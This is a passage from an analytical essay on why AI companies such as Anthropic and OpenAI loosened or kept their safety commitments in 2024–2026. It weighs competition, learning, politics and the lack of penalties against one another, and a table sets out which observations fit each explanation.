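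Companies that want to be more careful but fear losing ground would be likely to make these requests. A company that weakened its rules only because it had learned better would not need to bind its rivals. The requests could also be self-serving, because rules that only large companies can afford would protect the leaders, and blaming a race is more comfortable than admitting to one's own choices. But OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted delays before any rival had agreed to do the same, which makes it harder to believe that their concern was only for show.

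Statements from 2026 can't establish why the same people loosened a rule in 2024 or 2025. The models were weaker then, and Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the time. The pressure from rivals was probably at least as strong in 2026, with more money at stake, but the danger had become visible, and that was enough to make two companies stop for a while.

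### Which evidence separates the explanations?

Most of the evidence fits several explanations. The observations below are more useful because each fits at least one explanation poorly. "Learning" here includes discovering that a test was unreliable.

| Observation | Expected from | Surprising for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic loosened several rules before the 2024 election | Competition, learning | Politics |
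| Companies behind the frontier never published a framework | Lack of penalties | Competition |
| METR got less time with o3 than with o1 | Competition, demand | Learning, unless better tests made up for the lost time |
| Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold | Learning | Competition, politics |
| Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause and named competitors as a reason | Competition | Lack of penalties |
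| OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training on their own | Visible danger | Competition in its simplest form |

Competition best explains the changes where keeping a promise would have taken a company time or computing power. Anthropic would probably have kept some form of its pause commitment if it had had no rivals, because its main argument for dropping the commitment depends on having them. OpenAI would probably have shortened its tests anyway as it released more models, but by less. The case that competition caused the change on persuasion is weak, since people outside the competing companies shared OpenAI's stated reasons, and Google DeepMind faced the same rivals and did the opposite.

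Unlike competition, politics and the lack of penalties don't give a company a reason to hurry, but they make it easier to act on one. That may be why the explanations are so hard to separate in 2025, when rivals were close, tests were unreliable and the US government had stopped asking for commitments. Internal records of who raised which objections, and how the company responded, could separate them. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators the same access to a company as its employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. They may be able to observe how a company makes such decisions, but only for future changes.
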